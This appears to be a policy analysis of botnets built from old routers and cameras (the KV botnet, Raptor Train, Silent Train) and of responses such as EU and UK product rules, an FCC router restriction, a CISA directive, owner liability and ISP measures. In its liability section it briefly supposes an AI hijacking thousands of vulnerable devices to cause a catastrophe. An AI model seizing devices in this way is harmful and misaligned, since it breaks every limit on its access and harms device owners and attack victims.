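Arrests and seizures have little effect on either source of devices. In March 2026, American, Canadian and German authorities seized control servers of Aisuru, Kimwolf and two other botnets, which together had infected more than three million devices, according to FastNetMon's *Aisuru and KimWolf disrupted, but the botnet cycle continues*. Censys cites a Nokia report that Kimwolf then split into more than 20 competing botnets and that the number of devices taking part in attacks each day rose from about 1 million to 8 or 9 million.

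Old insecure devices still in use and new insecure ones need different remedies. A ban on default passwords in new products won't affect a camera from 2016, which someone has to unplug, replace or block. Rules for new products matter more for unsafe TV boxes, because replacing one with another of the same kind achieves nothing. We can't tell which problem is larger from the number of vulnerable devices alone. If devices last seven years on average, a stock of 300,000 vulnerable ones stays the same size if shops sell about 43,000 new ones a year, and would halve in about five years if those sales stopped.

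## How the KV botnet and Raptor Train drew on old devices

Hackers who only want to hide where they are connecting from need very few devices, while a botnet that floods websites with traffic gets stronger with every device it adds. The main part of the KV botnet, a relay network used by Chinese state hackers, usually had fewer than a hundred devices, most of them past end of life. Raptor Train, another Chinese botnet, had tens of thousands at a time, many of them probably still supported by their makers. Retiring end-of-life devices would therefore have removed most of the main part of the KV botnet but probably left many of Raptor Train's devices in place.

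### A relay network of about a hundred devices

Volt Typhoon is a Chinese state hacking group that breaks into American infrastructure, including energy, water and telecommunications networks. Zetter (2026) reports in *Silent Train* that government officials think it is preparing for a possible conflict over Taiwan. The group hid its location behind the KV botnet, which Black Lotus Labs described in *Routers Roasting on an Open Firewall* in December 2023. Black Lotus Labs is the research team of Lumen, an American telecommunications company that runs part of the internet's backbone. The team finds hijacked devices by looking for traffic between them and known control servers, so it can miss devices whose traffic takes another route.

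The KV botnet had been active since at least February 2022 and had two main parts. The KV cluster relayed traffic for manual break-ins, while the JDY cluster scanned the internet for possible targets.

In the summer of 2022, the KV cluster consisted mainly of Cisco RV320 and DrayTek Vigor routers. By November, most of its devices were Netgear ProSAFE small-business firewalls. A year later, the operators began hijacking Axis cameras. Black Lotus Labs describes the cluster as mainly end-of-life equipment. The Justice Department's *U.S. government disrupts botnet People’s Republic of China used to conceal hacking* (2024) reports that the vast majority of the botnet's routers were unsupported Cisco and Netgear models.

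In a typical month, the KV cluster had fewer than 100 infected devices. It grew to over 400 in November 2022, and the operators added more than 200 in the week before December 5, 2023. They could also rebuild it quickly. After several governments exposed Volt Typhoon in May 2023, the operators stopped work until August, then infected about 100 devices in a single wave.

The operators needed so few devices because they linked them into chains, with each device passing traffic to the next. In one chain, a ProSAFE firewall connected to a Cisco router in Cameroon, which kept up connections with two servers of a European renewable energy company for more than three months. Black Lotus Labs searched for such chains in Guam, a US island territory with large military bases, and in July 2022 found only two.

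Old routers and firewalls suited this work because many were available, their owners rarely had the skills to notice an intruder, and the devices could carry the extra traffic without slowing down much. Hackers could also get past location filters by choosing a device in the same country or even the same city as the target. But a hacker who needs an address in a particular city may have only a few suitable devices to choose from, even if there are many worldwide.

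The Justice Department writes that the routers were vulnerable because they had reached end of life. That is plausible, but Black Lotus Labs had not found out how the operators got in. The operators may have used a flaw discovered after support ended, or one that the last official update had already fixed.

Volt Typhoon also had competition for end-of-life devices. The KV malware deleted other malware it found, including that of a separate botnet infecting the same kinds of devices. Removing one operator's malware from a router can therefore leave it open to infection by another.

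The KV botnet may already have been using a large part of the supply of old routers. The security firm SecurityScorecard found that the botnet had compromised up to 325 of 1,116 end-of-life Cisco RV320 and RV325 routers, or 29 percent (The Hacker News, 2024). The 1,116 can't be all such routers in the world, because the JDY cluster alone had about 1,500 devices, all of them these two models at the time.

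### The contest in December 2023

The FBI obtained its first warrant against the botnet on December 6, 2023, then deleted the KV malware from hundreds of U.S. routers and blocked them from communicating with the devices that controlled the botnet.

The operators apparently noticed within days. Black Lotus Labs' *KV-botnet* (2024) reports that they worked for eight straight hours on December 8, nearly ten on December 9 and another hour on December 11. In that time, their server contacted 3,045 devices, including 2,158 Netgear ProSAFE firewalls and 310 Cisco routers. The internet scanning company Censys could see 6,613 ProSAFE devices worldwide, so the operators had tried about 33 percent of them. The 2,158 firewalls they contacted were more than twenty times as many as the whole cluster usually contained.

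It is less clear how many devices they infected. Black Lotus Labs gives a reinfection rate of 20.69 percent because 630 of the 3,045 devices communicated with the operators' server on more than one day that month. A second contact could mean that a device had lost the malware in a restart and been reinfected, or that the first attempt to infect it had failed. The totals are also rough. The report's timeline lists about 3,246 addresses for December 9 alone, more than the 3,045 it gives for the whole period.

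Lumen joined in by refusing to carry traffic to the operators' servers (null-routing). It blocked the main servers on December 12 and the backups on January 8. Black Lotus Labs saw no new control servers that month and concluded that the KV cluster was no longer effectively active.

The FBI's operation and Lumen's blocks came so close together that it is hard to tell which did more damage to the botnet. The FBI cleaned only routers in the United States, while the blocks also affected devices abroad whose traffic crossed Lumen's network. The operators failed even though they had a way into at least some of the thousands of ProSAFE firewalls still online.

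### JDY's return with other makers' devices

The FBI seems to have aimed its operation at the KV cluster, but it also affected the JDY cluster, which was inactive for about fifteen days and shrank from about 1,500 devices in December 2023 to about 650 in mid-January. Black Lotus Labs thinks the operators neglected JDY while they tried to rescue the KV cluster.

In June 2026, Black Lotus Labs reported that JDY was back above 1,500 devices, most of them in the United States. This was about its size before the takedown. Constantin (2026), in *A Chinese state-linked botnet has grown to 1,500 hacked routers*, describes the growth as a doubling, which is true only relative to the botnet's low point.

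The botnet's mix of devices had changed more than its size. In 2023 they were all Cisco RV320 and RV325 routers. By 2026 they also included equipment from Araknis, Mimosa Networks, Ubiquiti, DrayTek, Hikvision and Linksys. The operators' software runs on a family of processors that many router makers use, so adding another model may take little more than finding a way to break into it.

The operators may have added other models because the old Cisco routers were disappearing. If owners kept these routers for another seven years on average and retired them at a steady rate, about 30 percent would have gone between December 2023 and June 2026. That loss alone would hardly have forced the operators to add other models. FBI notices may have persuaded some more owners to replace their routers, and a botnet built from only two models is also easier for defenders to recognise. Black Lotus Labs does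 not report how many of the newer devices are past end of life, so it is unclear whether JDY still depends on old equipment.

The JDY cluster remains useful to its operators. When a new flaw in Fortinet equipment became public, JDY immediately began scanning more Fortinet devices, presumably to find vulnerable ones before their owners could patch them. Most of the addresses it scanned belonged to networks of the US military and associated organisations.

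### Volt Typhoon's replacement for the KV cluster

Volt Typhoon had a replacement ready before the FBI acted. Black Lotus Labs' *Silent Train* (2026) dates the replacement's first consistent activity to November 2023. Volt Typhoon used it more heavily after the takedown.

Silent Train has no fixed set of devices. The hackers build a short chain of hijacked machines for a single break-in, and Zetter reports that they then discard it, even if they plan to attack the same target again. Kapko (2026) reports in *Researchers uncover Volt Typhoon’s covert, ephemeral network* that they can assemble a new chain in under two minutes and use it for about four hours on average. Michael Horka, who led the research, told Kapko that the number of devices in use at any moment is "effectively close to zero" and that "there isn't one network to take down".

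The chains still include home equipment. *Volt Typhoon targeted enterprise control planes via ever-changing "Silent Train" relay network* (Zorz, 2026) lists TP-Link and Netgear routers, along with Fortinet and Cisco business equipment and some servers. Kapko counts more than 27 classes of device, but that figure seems to include products the hackers targeted as well as those they used as relays.

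Discarding each chain uses up devices faster than the KV cluster did, though the total need not be large. A group that built ten chains of five devices every day and never reused a device would need about 18,000 devices a year. Wang and colleagues' 2021 count of devices from retired models was more than a hundred times that number, although some of the addresses were out of date.

### Seventeen days in Raptor Train

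Raptor Train was much larger. The Beijing company Integrity Technology Group developed and controlled it, according to the Justice Department's *Court-Authorized Operation Disrupts Worldwide Botnet* (2024). The FBI also holds the company responsible for the break-ins of Flax Typhoon, a hacking group that has mainly targeted Taiwan.

Black Lotus Labs traced Raptor Train back to May 2020. The botnet had about 10,000 active devices before a campaign that began in May 2023, and it peaked at over 60,000 that June. It had fewer than 10,000 in early 2024 but grew to about 30,000 by August. The operators took over more than 200,000 devices in total after mid-2023.

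Black Lotus Labs' *Derailing the Raptor Train* (2024) identifies more than 20 types of device in the botnet, including routers from Asus, TP-Link, Zyxel and MikroTik, cameras from Hikvision, D-Link and Axis, video recorders from Shenzhen TVT, and network storage units from QNAP and Synology.

In a sample of about 30,000 devices, a device stayed in the botnet for only 17.44 days on average. The malware was based on the original Mirai and, like it, usually ran only in memory, so a restart removed it. The operators could have made it survive restarts by having it write itself to the device's permanent storage, but that takes extra work for each type of device and leaves evidence for investigators to find.

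The operators had little reason to make their malware survive a restart, because there were so many vulnerable devices and so many ways into them. If a device restarted, they could infect it again or infect another. Black Lotus Labs calls this "inherent" persistence, meaning that the botnet lasted although most of the infections did not.

The number of new infections this required follows from a simple relation. In a botnet of steady size, the number of active devices equals the number of infections per day multiplied by the average stay in days. For 30,000 devices that stay 17.44 days, the operators need

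30,000 ÷ 17.44 ≈ 1,720 infections a day

or more than 600,000 a year. Black Lotus Labs counted only a little over 200,000 different devices in about fifteen months, which suggests that many of them joined more than once. The average stay may also be an underestimate, because a device that gets a new internet address can look as if it has left the botnet.

This way of working depends on a plentiful supply of vulnerable devices. If they became scarce, operators would have more reason to keep each one and could use malware that survives restarts, as other botnets such as Mozi already do. Early reductions in the supply could therefore make a botnet more expensive to run without making it smaller.

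### Why the official count is so much higher

The FBI's *People's Republic of China-Linked Actors Compromise Routers and IoT Devices* (2024) is an advisory about the same botnet, published on September 18 by American agencies and their allies. The advisory's numbers are much larger than most of those from Black Lotus Labs.

| Count | Number of devices | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Active at the June 2023 peak | Over 60,000 | Black Lotus Labs |
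| Active in August 2024 | About 30,000 | Black Lotus Labs |
| Conscripted since mid-2023 | Over 200,000 | Black Lotus Labs |
| In the botnet as of June 2024 | Over 260,000 | FBI |
| Records in the operators' database | Over 1.2 million | FBI |

Most of the gap is probably because devices kept leaving the botnet and returning. Black Lotus Labs' lower figures include only devices in contact with a control server during a given period. The figure of 260,000 is much closer to the lab's running total, so it probably includes many devices that had dropped out but that the operators could reinfect. The FBI does not explain how it decided which devices belonged to the botnet in June 2024.

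The database covered current and former victims. It included more than 385,000 different devices in the United States, about three times the 126,000 American devices in the June 2024 count. If the same ratio held in other countries, the database would cover around 800,000 different devices, and the remaining records would be repeats.

The two sources also differ on where the devices were. Black Lotus Labs found the most in the United States, followed by Taiwan, Vietnam and Brazil. The FBI's table lists countries with as few as 2,000 devices but omits Taiwan, and it lists only 800 devices for all of South America. The FBI must have counted a partly different set of machines, so the length of the counting period can't explain the entire gap.

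The FBI's table lists 236,000 devices, or 89 percent, as having x86 processors, the kind found in most personal computers and servers. Home routers and cameras mostly use MIPS or ARM processors, which account for about 26,700 devices. Some firewalls and storage units have x86 processors, but it would be surprising if they made up nearly nine tenths of a botnet widely described as routers and cameras.

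The operators' software may have recorded x86 whenever it could not identify a processor, or the count may include many hijacked servers. The 26,700 devices with MIPS and ARM processors are close to the 30,000 that Black Lotus Labs saw active two months later. That may be a coincidence, but it would also be consistent with most of the other entries being something else.

### How many still had support

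The FBI's advisory is the most important evidence against blaming such botnets on old equipment alone. The FBI writes that devices past end of life are more vulnerable, but that many devices in Raptor Train were "likely still supported by their respective vendors". It gives no percentage.

The FBI found at least 50 versions of the Linux operating system on the devices. Their kernels, the core of the operating system, ranged from version 2.6, first released in 2003, to version 5.4, first released in 2019. From these versions, the FBI concluded that some devices had lost support as early as 2016 while others still had it in 2024.

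Such version numbers are a weak guide to whether a maker still supports its product. Linux developers stopped maintaining the last long-term version of 2.6 in early 2016, so the FBI's date may refer to the kernel rather than to any maker's promised support. Makers also put old software into new products, so a camera with a very old kernel could still be getting security updates.

The processor data add another doubt. If most of the 260,000 machines were servers or business equipment, many could have been supported even if nearly all the routers and cameras no longer were.

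The FBI's conclusion is still believable, because the operators got in mainly through known vulnerabilities, and many owners of supported devices don't install patches. The advisory lists the 2023 MikroTik flaw, which owners could fix with an update without buying a new router. Black Lotus Labs thinks the operators also used zero-days.

### Would retiring old models have stopped them?

| | KV cluster | Raptor Train |
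|---|---|---|
| Active devices | Usually under 100 | From under 10,000 to over 60,000 |
| Age | Mostly past end of life | Mixed, with many probably still supported |
| Way in | Not found | Known flaws and probably some zero-days |
| Takedown | FBI cleaned hundreds of American routers; Lumen blocked the control servers | FBI took over the control servers and disabled the malware |
| Recovery | None seen; Volt Typhoon moved to Silent Train | Unclear, though the company behind it remained active |

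If every end-of-life Cisco, Netgear and DrayTek device had been taken out of use in 2022, the KV cluster could not have existed in the form that Black Lotus Labs found. Removing most of them would have achieved much less. If 98.5 percent of the 6,613 ProSAFE firewalls had been removed, the remaining 99 would still have been enough for the botnet in a typical month. Ordinary replacement would take almost thirty years to remove that many if firewalls last seven years on average.

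That estimate may be too pessimistic, because the last 99 firewalls might all have been in the wrong places, and a few dozen scattered over Europe would be little use to hackers who wanted addresses in Guam. But Volt Typhoon was already hijacking Axis cameras as well by the end of November 2023, and Silent Train uses business equipment as well as home routers.

Raptor Train would have survived the loss of its end-of-life devices much more easily. If half of its 260,000 devices were past end of life, retiring them would have left 130,000. Even if the share was nine in ten, which is hard to reconcile with the FBI's statement that many were likely still supported, the remaining 26,000 would have been nearly as many as the operators kept active in August 2024. Shrinking the botnet much further would have required owners to patch their supported devices, and the operators could have responded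 by hijacking other models.

The Australian Cyber Security Centre explains in newer guidance that Chinese relay networks consist mostly of SOHO routers but also include any vulnerable device that hackers can exploit in large numbers. A popular supported model that few owners patch can fit that description as well as a retired one. CISA and agencies in several other countries signed a warning on the same subject on April 23, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Cyber Agency Warns About China Threats in Compromised Devices* (2026).

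### What removing the malware changed

The KV takedown deprived Volt Typhoon of a relay network it had used for well over a year. In June 2026, Black Lotus Labs still described the KV cluster as largely defunct. However, the routers themselves were no safer than before. The Justice Department acknowledged that the FBI's protective measures were temporary and that restarting a router would undo them and leave it open to reinfection.

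The FBI's operation against Raptor Train in September 2024 reached far more devices, and not only routers in the United States. According to the Justice Department, the botnet had more than 200,000 devices in the United States and elsewhere. The FBI took over the operators' servers and used them to send disabling commands to the malware. Somebody tried to stop this by flooding the FBI's systems with traffic, but failed.

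The commands disabled the malware but did not fix the flaws that had let it in, so any group that knew a way into one of these devices could have infected it the next day. Devices stayed in the botnet for only 17 days on average, so its operators were already replacing them regularly. Losing the control servers and the software behind them probably hurt the operators more than losing the devices.

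Integrity Technology Group stayed in business after the Raptor Train takedown. The FBI's *Chinese Government-linked Cyber Threat Actors Combine Automated and Hands-on Hacking Tools* (2026), published in October, describes hackers who work with the company's help and use "large-scale botnets". The evidence comes from several investigations of the company, and some of it may predate the takedown, so it doesn't prove that anyone has rebuilt Raptor Train.

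After both operations, the FBI notified American owners, often through their internet providers. After the first, it also urged them to replace end-of-life routers. Replacement was the only step that could have permanently reduced the number of vulnerable devices, but nobody seems to have published how many owners followed the advice.

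## How quickly new rules reach devices already in use

After the KV botnet takedown, the FBI could only urge owners to replace their old routers. A hardening incentive adds a rule, a cost or a payment to such advice. How soon it works depends largely on whether it applies to new devices or to those already installed.

Rules for new devices bind manufacturers, who usually get a few years to prepare after a legislature passes the rule. Manufacturers then redesign their products, shops sell their old stock, and households replace their devices at their usual pace. An incentive aimed at installed devices, such as ordering their removal or making their owners liable, avoids the wait for redesigned products because supported replacements are already on sale. It still requires a law or an order, and it usually depends on a very large number of people acting sooner than they otherwise would.

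### European and British rules for new devices

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers most hardware and software sold in the EU, according to Hogan Lovells' *EU Cyber Resilience Act*. The security rules in Britain's Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act cover connected consumer products.

| | EU | Britain |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal | September 2022 | November 2021 |
| Adoption | October 2024 | December 2022 |
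| Main duties begin | December 11, 2027 | April 29, 2024 |
| From proposal to start | 5 years 3 months | 2 years 5 months |
| Support period | At least five years, or the expected time in use if shorter | Any length, but the maker must publish it |

The British rules took less than half as long, but they require much less. Makers may not give every unit the same default password, and they must publish a contact for reporting flaws and a minimum support period. A maker can promise one year of updates, as Beko did for its tumble dryers, and still comply.

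The EU will also require makers to sell products without known exploitable flaws, fix new flaws throughout the support period and, where applicable, turn on automatic security updates by default. Automatic updates would help with the many supported devices whose owners never install a patch.

Five years of support is shorter than the assumed seven-year life of a router. If every maker gave exactly five years from purchase and every router lasted exactly seven, 29 percent of routers in use would be unsupported at any time. If owners instead retired routers at random, after seven years on average, the share would be 49 percent. Under the Act, makers must consider how long people can reasonably expect to use a product, so some routers should get more than the five-year minimum.

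Old stock adds to the delay. The Act exempts units that makers put on the EU market before December 11, 2027, unless someone substantially modifies them later, so shops can keep selling routers they already have. Such sales can continue for years, as they did for retired D-Link models on Amazon. Even without old stock, replacement at the seven-year pace would take until late 2032 to bring half of European routers under the new rules.

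Some improvement should come before the EU's Cyber Resilience Act fully applies. Wireless devices sold in the EU have had to meet a narrower set of security requirements since August 2025, a year later than first planned. Those requirements end on the day the Act fully applies, according to *EU*, a notice from CAICT, a Chinese telecommunications research institute.

One part of the Act already covers devices in people's homes. Since September 11, 2026, makers have had to send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in one of their products, including products sold before the Act. The Brussels Times' *EU mandates rapid disclosure of cyber vulnerabilities in digital products* (2026) reports that a full notification must follow within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of a fix or workaround. Makers must also tell affected users.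 The rule doesn't require makers to patch models they retired years ago, but more owners may hear that they should replace those devices.

### Possible delays to the European rules

The main dates in the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* calendar have not changed, but the technical standards are late. These standards turn the Act's general requirements into specific ones that a maker can test a router against. In July 2026, the Commission published a draft that would postpone the deadlines for several of them by two months. cyberresilienceact.eu's *The Commission's Draft Amendment Pushes the CRA's 2026 Harmonised-Standard Deadlines Back* (2026) lists the proposed deadlines as October 31 for standards on handling vulnerabilities and December 31 for those on particular products. Both are deadlines for delivering draft standards to the Commission, which can then take months to approve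 them.

The Act classes routers as "important" products, so their makers can certify them without an outside assessor only if they apply an approved standard, an equivalent EU specification or a European security certificate. By July 30, the Commission had not approved a standard for any product category, and its calendar includes further standards due on October 30, 2027, six weeks before the Act fully applies. If outside assessors can't keep up, some compliant routers could reach shops late. Customers would then probably keep their old routers for longer or buy whatever was left in stock.

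### The American restriction on foreign-made routers

On March 23, 2026, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which must approve radio equipment before anyone can sell it in the United States, stopped approving new consumer routers produced abroad. It acted three days after receiving a security assessment from an interagency body convened by the White House. None of the other rules for new devices took effect nearly as fast, but this one doesn't remove routers already in use.

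A router counts as foreign if any major stage of its production, including design, takes place abroad. The restriction covers routers that internet providers supply, but not models made only for enterprise or industrial use, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *FCC Bans New Foreign-Made Consumer Routers* (2026). Shops can still sell models that the FCC approved earlier. Makers of new models can ask the Department of War or the Department of Homeland Security for an exemption, called a Conditional Approval, but must present a plan for moving production to the United States.

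The assessment, which the FCC (2026) published in full, argues mainly that dependence on foreign routers could disrupt the economy and national defense if the supply failed, and that attackers could use weaknesses in these routers against critical infrastructure. It cites break-ins by Volt Typhoon and Flax Typhoon as examples of the second risk. It also warns of possible backdoors built in during production.

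Wallsten (2026), in *The FCC Got the Router Ban Wrong. It Knew Better*, replies that Volt Typhoon mainly used routers from Cisco and Netgear, both American companies, which had stopped issuing updates for those models. He would prefer restrictions on particular makers and a duty on all makers to maintain their software. Evidence from the KV botnet supports his point about the routers' age. The concern about where routers are made also has some basis, since the China-made ZBT routers shipped with implants, but a rule that treats Finnish and Chinese routers alike is a crude way to address it.

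Another objection is that the restriction could keep old routers in use. The Internet Governance Project (2026) expects people to hold on to old equipment because new models will cost more and there will be fewer to choose from. The security company Malwarebytes raises the same concern in *New FCC router ban could leave home networks less secure*. The effect is plausible but probably small so far, because models approved before March are still on sale and several makers have won exemptions. Netgear's and Adtran's exemptions run until October 2027, according to Security Business' *The Smart Money* (2026). Telecompaper's *Asus wins Covered List exemption for consumer router line-up* reports that Asus has one for its whole consumer range.

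The risk will grow if the restriction lasts and exemptions lapse. A router designed in 2025 could still be on sale in 2030. If its maker counts the support period from launch, someone who buys it then may get few or no updates.

The FCC has already had to make exceptions for such older designs. Its *Verizon Communications Inc. Petition for Expedited Waiver* (2026) lets Verizon's suppliers change memory chips and other parts in approved routers until June 2027, because some parts are scarce and others are no longer made. The changes must not improve a router's performance. AT&T and the members of two internet provider associations have similar waivers, according to Telecompaper's *FCC issues Covered List waiver for ISP-modified internet routers*.

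### Why the FCC had to permit security updates

The restriction nearly stopped security updates for routers that people already owned. An October 2025 rule bars manufacturers from modifying equipment on the FCC's list of security risks, even by updating its software, so adding foreign-made routers to that list would have prohibited patches for most routers in American homes.

The FCC avoided this with a waiver on the same day, *Office of Engineering and Technology Announces Waiver of Prohibitions* (2026), which allowed updates that protect consumers to continue until at least March 1, 2027. Wallsten pointed out that if the waiver then expired, the FCC would be creating the kind of unpatched router that Volt Typhoon had exploited. Security Business put the number of homes at risk at 109 million.

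Both warnings came before May 8, when the FCC's engineering office extended the permission until at least January 1, 2029 (*Office of Engineering and Technology Announces Extension and Expansion of Waiver*, 2026). The office also broadened it to include software changes that require an FCC filing, and promised to recommend that the Commission consider a permanent rule. Permanent rules for previously approved equipment were still pending on October 27, according to the law firm Wiley's *Covered List Roundup*.

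Patches are therefore no longer at risk of becoming illegal in 2027, but makers don't know whether they will be allowed after 2028. The waiver permits updates but does not require them, so a maker that has retired a model can still leave its flaws unpatched.

### An order to remove old devices

In February 2026, CISA issued Binding Operational Directive 26-02, which requires US federal civilian agencies to remove edge devices that no longer get security updates. The directive covers equipment including routers, firewalls, switches, wireless access points and IoT edge devices, according to Help Net Security.

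| Deadline | What agencies must do |
|---|---|
| Immediately | Update supported devices that run unsupported software |
| May 2026 | Report which devices on CISA's list they have |
| February 2027 | Remove the unsupported devices on that list |
| August 2027 | Remove all other unsupported edge devices they have found |
| February 2028 | Have a permanent process for tracking devices as they approach end of support |

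SANS, a security training organisation, notes an exception for mission-critical systems. Even so, an agency that meets these deadlines will have removed its old routers within eighteen months, before the main duties of the Cyber Resilience Act take effect.

The directive can work this quickly because CISA can give agencies orders and the agencies own the equipment. They have technical staff and the budgets to buy supported replacements straight away. The directive also covers equipment that contractors manage and services that they host for an agency, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law. It does not cover the armed forces, state governments, private companies or households, so it will do very little to reduce the number of devices that botnets use.

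Businesses can't easily follow CISA's example either, because its list of unsupported devices is not public, according to GovCIO Media & Research's *CISA Tells Agencies to Remove These Vulnerable Edge Devices*. A dentist with an old firewall would have to look up its end-of-support date on the maker's website, if the maker publishes one.

Federal policy required agencies in 2016 to phase out unsupported equipment as rapidly as possible. Ten years later, CISA evidently still thought agencies had enough of it to need deadlines. If organisations with technical staff can ignore a general duty for that long, one on households would probably achieve even less.

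### Whether owners could be held responsible

The kind of liability Vitalik Buterin proposed would change what owners do only if they knew their router was a risk and believed that somebody could trace the harm to it.

Most owners probably don't know whether their router is still supported, since few ever update their firmware and support dates are often hard to find. A law could address this by making owners liable only after they receive a letter naming the model and the date its support ended. This would also answer much of Zvi Mowshowitz's fairness objection, but sending the letters would require knowing who owns which router, and there is no register of owners.

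Tracing harm to one device is harder still. When a botnet floods a website, the victim may record tens of thousands of addresses, each responsible for a tiny part of the traffic. When a hacker uses a chain of relays, the victim sees only the last relay, and the chain may exist for only a few hours. An investigator would need the internet provider's records to match an address to a customer, and might then find that the router had restarted and no longer held any trace of the break-in.

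The owner could also argue that their router made no difference because the hacker would have used another. That is often true when millions of vulnerable devices are online. A legislature could remove this defense by making everyone who owns a device in the botnet liable for the whole loss, but the few owners investigators identified would then pay for everyone else.

If a household leases its router, the internet provider owns it, and the household might at most count as its operator. Liability for owners would therefore fall partly on providers, which have far more money than households and know which models they have supplied. That seems closer to Buterin's aim of reaching parties who can pay.

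### What the penalty would be worth

Whether liability persuades an owner to act depends on the expected penalty, which is the size of the penalty multiplied by the chance of having to pay it. Suppose that each year there is a probability *p* of a catastrophe that causes damage *D*, and that the AI responsible takes over *k* of the *N* vulnerable devices at random. If a court divides the damage equally among the owners of those devices, the expected penalty per vulnerable device is

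*p* × (*k*/*N*) × (*D*/*k*) = *pD*/*N*

The number of hijacked devices doesn't change each owner's expected share of the damage, because a larger botnet makes each owner more likely to be in it but also spreads the damage over more people.

If a catastrophe has a 1 percent chance of happening each year and would cause $10 billion in damage, divided among 10 million vulnerable devices, the expected penalty is $10 per device per year. A $100 router that lasts seven years costs about $14 a year, so even a perfectly informed owner who expected the court to find everyone would have slightly too little reason to replace the old one. All of these inputs are assumptions, and damage of $1 trillion would raise the expected penalty a hundredfold.

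Realistic limits lower the expected penalty again, however. If the AI used 10,000 devices, each owner's share of $10 billion would be $1 million, which few households could pay. If courts could collect at most $20,000 from each owner, the expected penalty would fall to 20 cents a year. If investigators also identified only one owner in ten, it would fall to 2 cents. A larger catastrophe would no longer raise the expected penalty, because the owner's savings limit how much courts can collect.

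The penalty would deter owners least at the start, when there are the most vulnerable devices to remove, and more as those devices became scarce. If only 100,000 were left and the AI still took over 10,000 of them, each owner would have a one in ten chance of being involved, and the expected penalty would be $20 a year before allowing for tracing.

A small charge that owners were certain to pay would probably work better. If a provider added $5 a month to the bill of any customer who kept an unsupported router after a warning, that customer would pay $60 a year, thousands of times the 2 cents in the example above. The provider could stop the charge once it detected a supported model on the line. The charge would burden poor households most unless they got a free or subsidised router.

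### Insurers and providers as the responsible party

Household insurers could in principle cover the risk and require better equipment in return. But the expected loss is a few dollars a year or less, which is too little for an insurer to pay for router inspections. Insurers would more likely exclude such claims or add the same small amount to every premium. An owner who pays the same premium whatever router they have saves nothing by replacing it.

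Asking for the router's model at renewal would cost insurers little if they could look up when its support ends. The EU rules should make that date easier to find for new products, because manufacturers will have to state its month and year. Business insurers have more at stake for each customer, so they are more likely to check equipment and refuse cover for an unsupported firewall.

Internet providers are better placed to respond. On the same assumptions, a provider responsible for 5 million of the 10 million vulnerable devices would face an expected cost of $50 million a year, and it could not count on avoiding payment because it lacked the money or was hard to find. That cost would not quite justify buying 5 million new routers, at about $71 million a year over their lifetime, but it would easily justify a remote update or a filter against outside logins, which cost far less per customer.

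### Would liability work faster than product rules?

Supporters of owner liability can point out that it applies to every old device on the day it takes effect. Suppose a liability law and a product rule pass on the same day, and liability starts immediately while makers get three years to prepare. If one owner in five responds to liability by unplugging or replacing a vulnerable device, the number of vulnerable devices falls by 20 percent almost at once. With routers lasting seven years on average, the product rule would take about four and a half years to achieve the same reduction. Large companies might act before the liability law took effect, because their lawyers and insurers would anticipate it.

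If one owner in five read about a new law and reacted within weeks, they would probably be those who already install patches, so the devices they removed would be among the least likely to join a botnet. The other owners may not take the law seriously until a court has made somebody pay, which under Buterin's proposal could happen only after a catastrophe and perhaps years of litigation.

Passing a liability law can also take as long as passing a product rule. In September 2022, the European Commission proposed a revised Product Liability Directive, which makes manufacturers liable for some damage caused by defective software, including damage that results from a failure to provide security updates. It applies only to products put on the market after December 9, 2026, more than four years after the proposal. A law that made owners liable could cover older devices, because it would penalise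 keeping a device after the law took effect rather than the original sale. But since legislators gave companies four years' notice, they would probably give households some notice too.

Liability could affect business equipment and provider-owned routers sooner than product rules would, because a few thousand organisations could each act on many devices. For household routers and cameras, the expected penalty looks too small and uncertain for liability's early start to matter much.

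### Replacement and disconnection by internet providers

Providers can act without waiting for a lawsuit, because most can change the settings on routers they supply and all of them control their customers' connections.

| Measure | Who must act | How soon it could work |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking outside logins | Provider | Within days |
| Remote update | Maker writes the fix, provider installs it | Days to weeks once a fix exists |
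| Quarantine | Provider, then the customer | Days to weeks |
| New router from the provider | Provider sends it, customer plugs it in | Months for one model, years for all |
| Owner liability | Legislature, then every owner | Quickly for owners who respond, once a law is in force |

Blocking is the quickest because customers don't have to do anything. It probably explains why Mirai almost disappeared from Telefónica Colombia's network. But filtering outside logins does little against a botnet like Kimwolf, which spread through relays already inside the home. Filters can also cut off customers who have a good reason to log in remotely.

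Quarantine puts more pressure on the customer. It helped to clear Mirai from homes in Çetin and colleagues' experiment, but those customers' devices were already infected. A provider that quarantined every unsupported router would cut off people whose connection worked and whose device might never be hijacked, and many would complain or move to a competitor. It would also have to keep emergency calls working for customers who phone over the internet. If a rule applied to all providers, they would at least not have to fear losing customers to a more lenient competitor.

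Replacement is the only measure in the table that permanently solves the problem of an unsupported router, but it is slow and expensive. If providers supply the routers in about 70 percent of the 109 million homes that Security Business counted, they manage roughly 76 million. At the seven-year pace, they replace about 11 million a year. If half of the 76 million were unsupported and had to be replaced within two years, providers would need 19 million a year, at a total cost of $3.8 billion if each router cost $100. Suppliers might not be able to deliver that many, since Verizon already needed permission to change memory chips because of shortages.

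An earlier American programme shows that public funding for such costs can fall short. Congress provided $1.9 billion to help small carriers remove Huawei and ZTE equipment from their networks. The Internet Governance Project reports that the carriers asked for nearly $5 billion, and that many began removing equipment without enough money to finish replacing it. The carriers knew where their equipment was, but a household programme would also have to locate old routers and persuade millions of people to unpack and plug in new ones.

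Providers could narrow the task by starting with models that have a known serious flaw and no patch. They can find these in their own records and could probably replace one such model within months. They have no similar records of routers that customers bought themselves, or of the cameras and TV boxes connected to routers, and would often discover those devices only after an attack had begun.

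## Calculating how fast the vulnerable population shrinks

A rule for new devices works only through turnover, as new devices replace old ones. We can estimate how long turnover takes from how long devices last. Nobody seems to have published such an estimate for routers, so we calculated our own, using a mean service life of five to ten years, with seven as the working figure.

Suppose a town has 700 routers. Each lasts exactly seven years, and residents buy 100 a year to replace the 100 that wear out. Five years after a security rule takes effect for new routers, residents have bought 500 routers made under the rule and still have 200 older ones. The unhardened share, meaning the fraction of devices in use that were made before the rule and not since fixed, is 200 out of 700, or 29 percent.

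### A formula for turnover

Routers don't all last the same length of time. Let *S*(*u*) be the fraction of devices still in use *u* years after purchase, and let *m* be their mean life. If the number of devices in use stays at *N*, owners buy *N*/*m* new ones a year.

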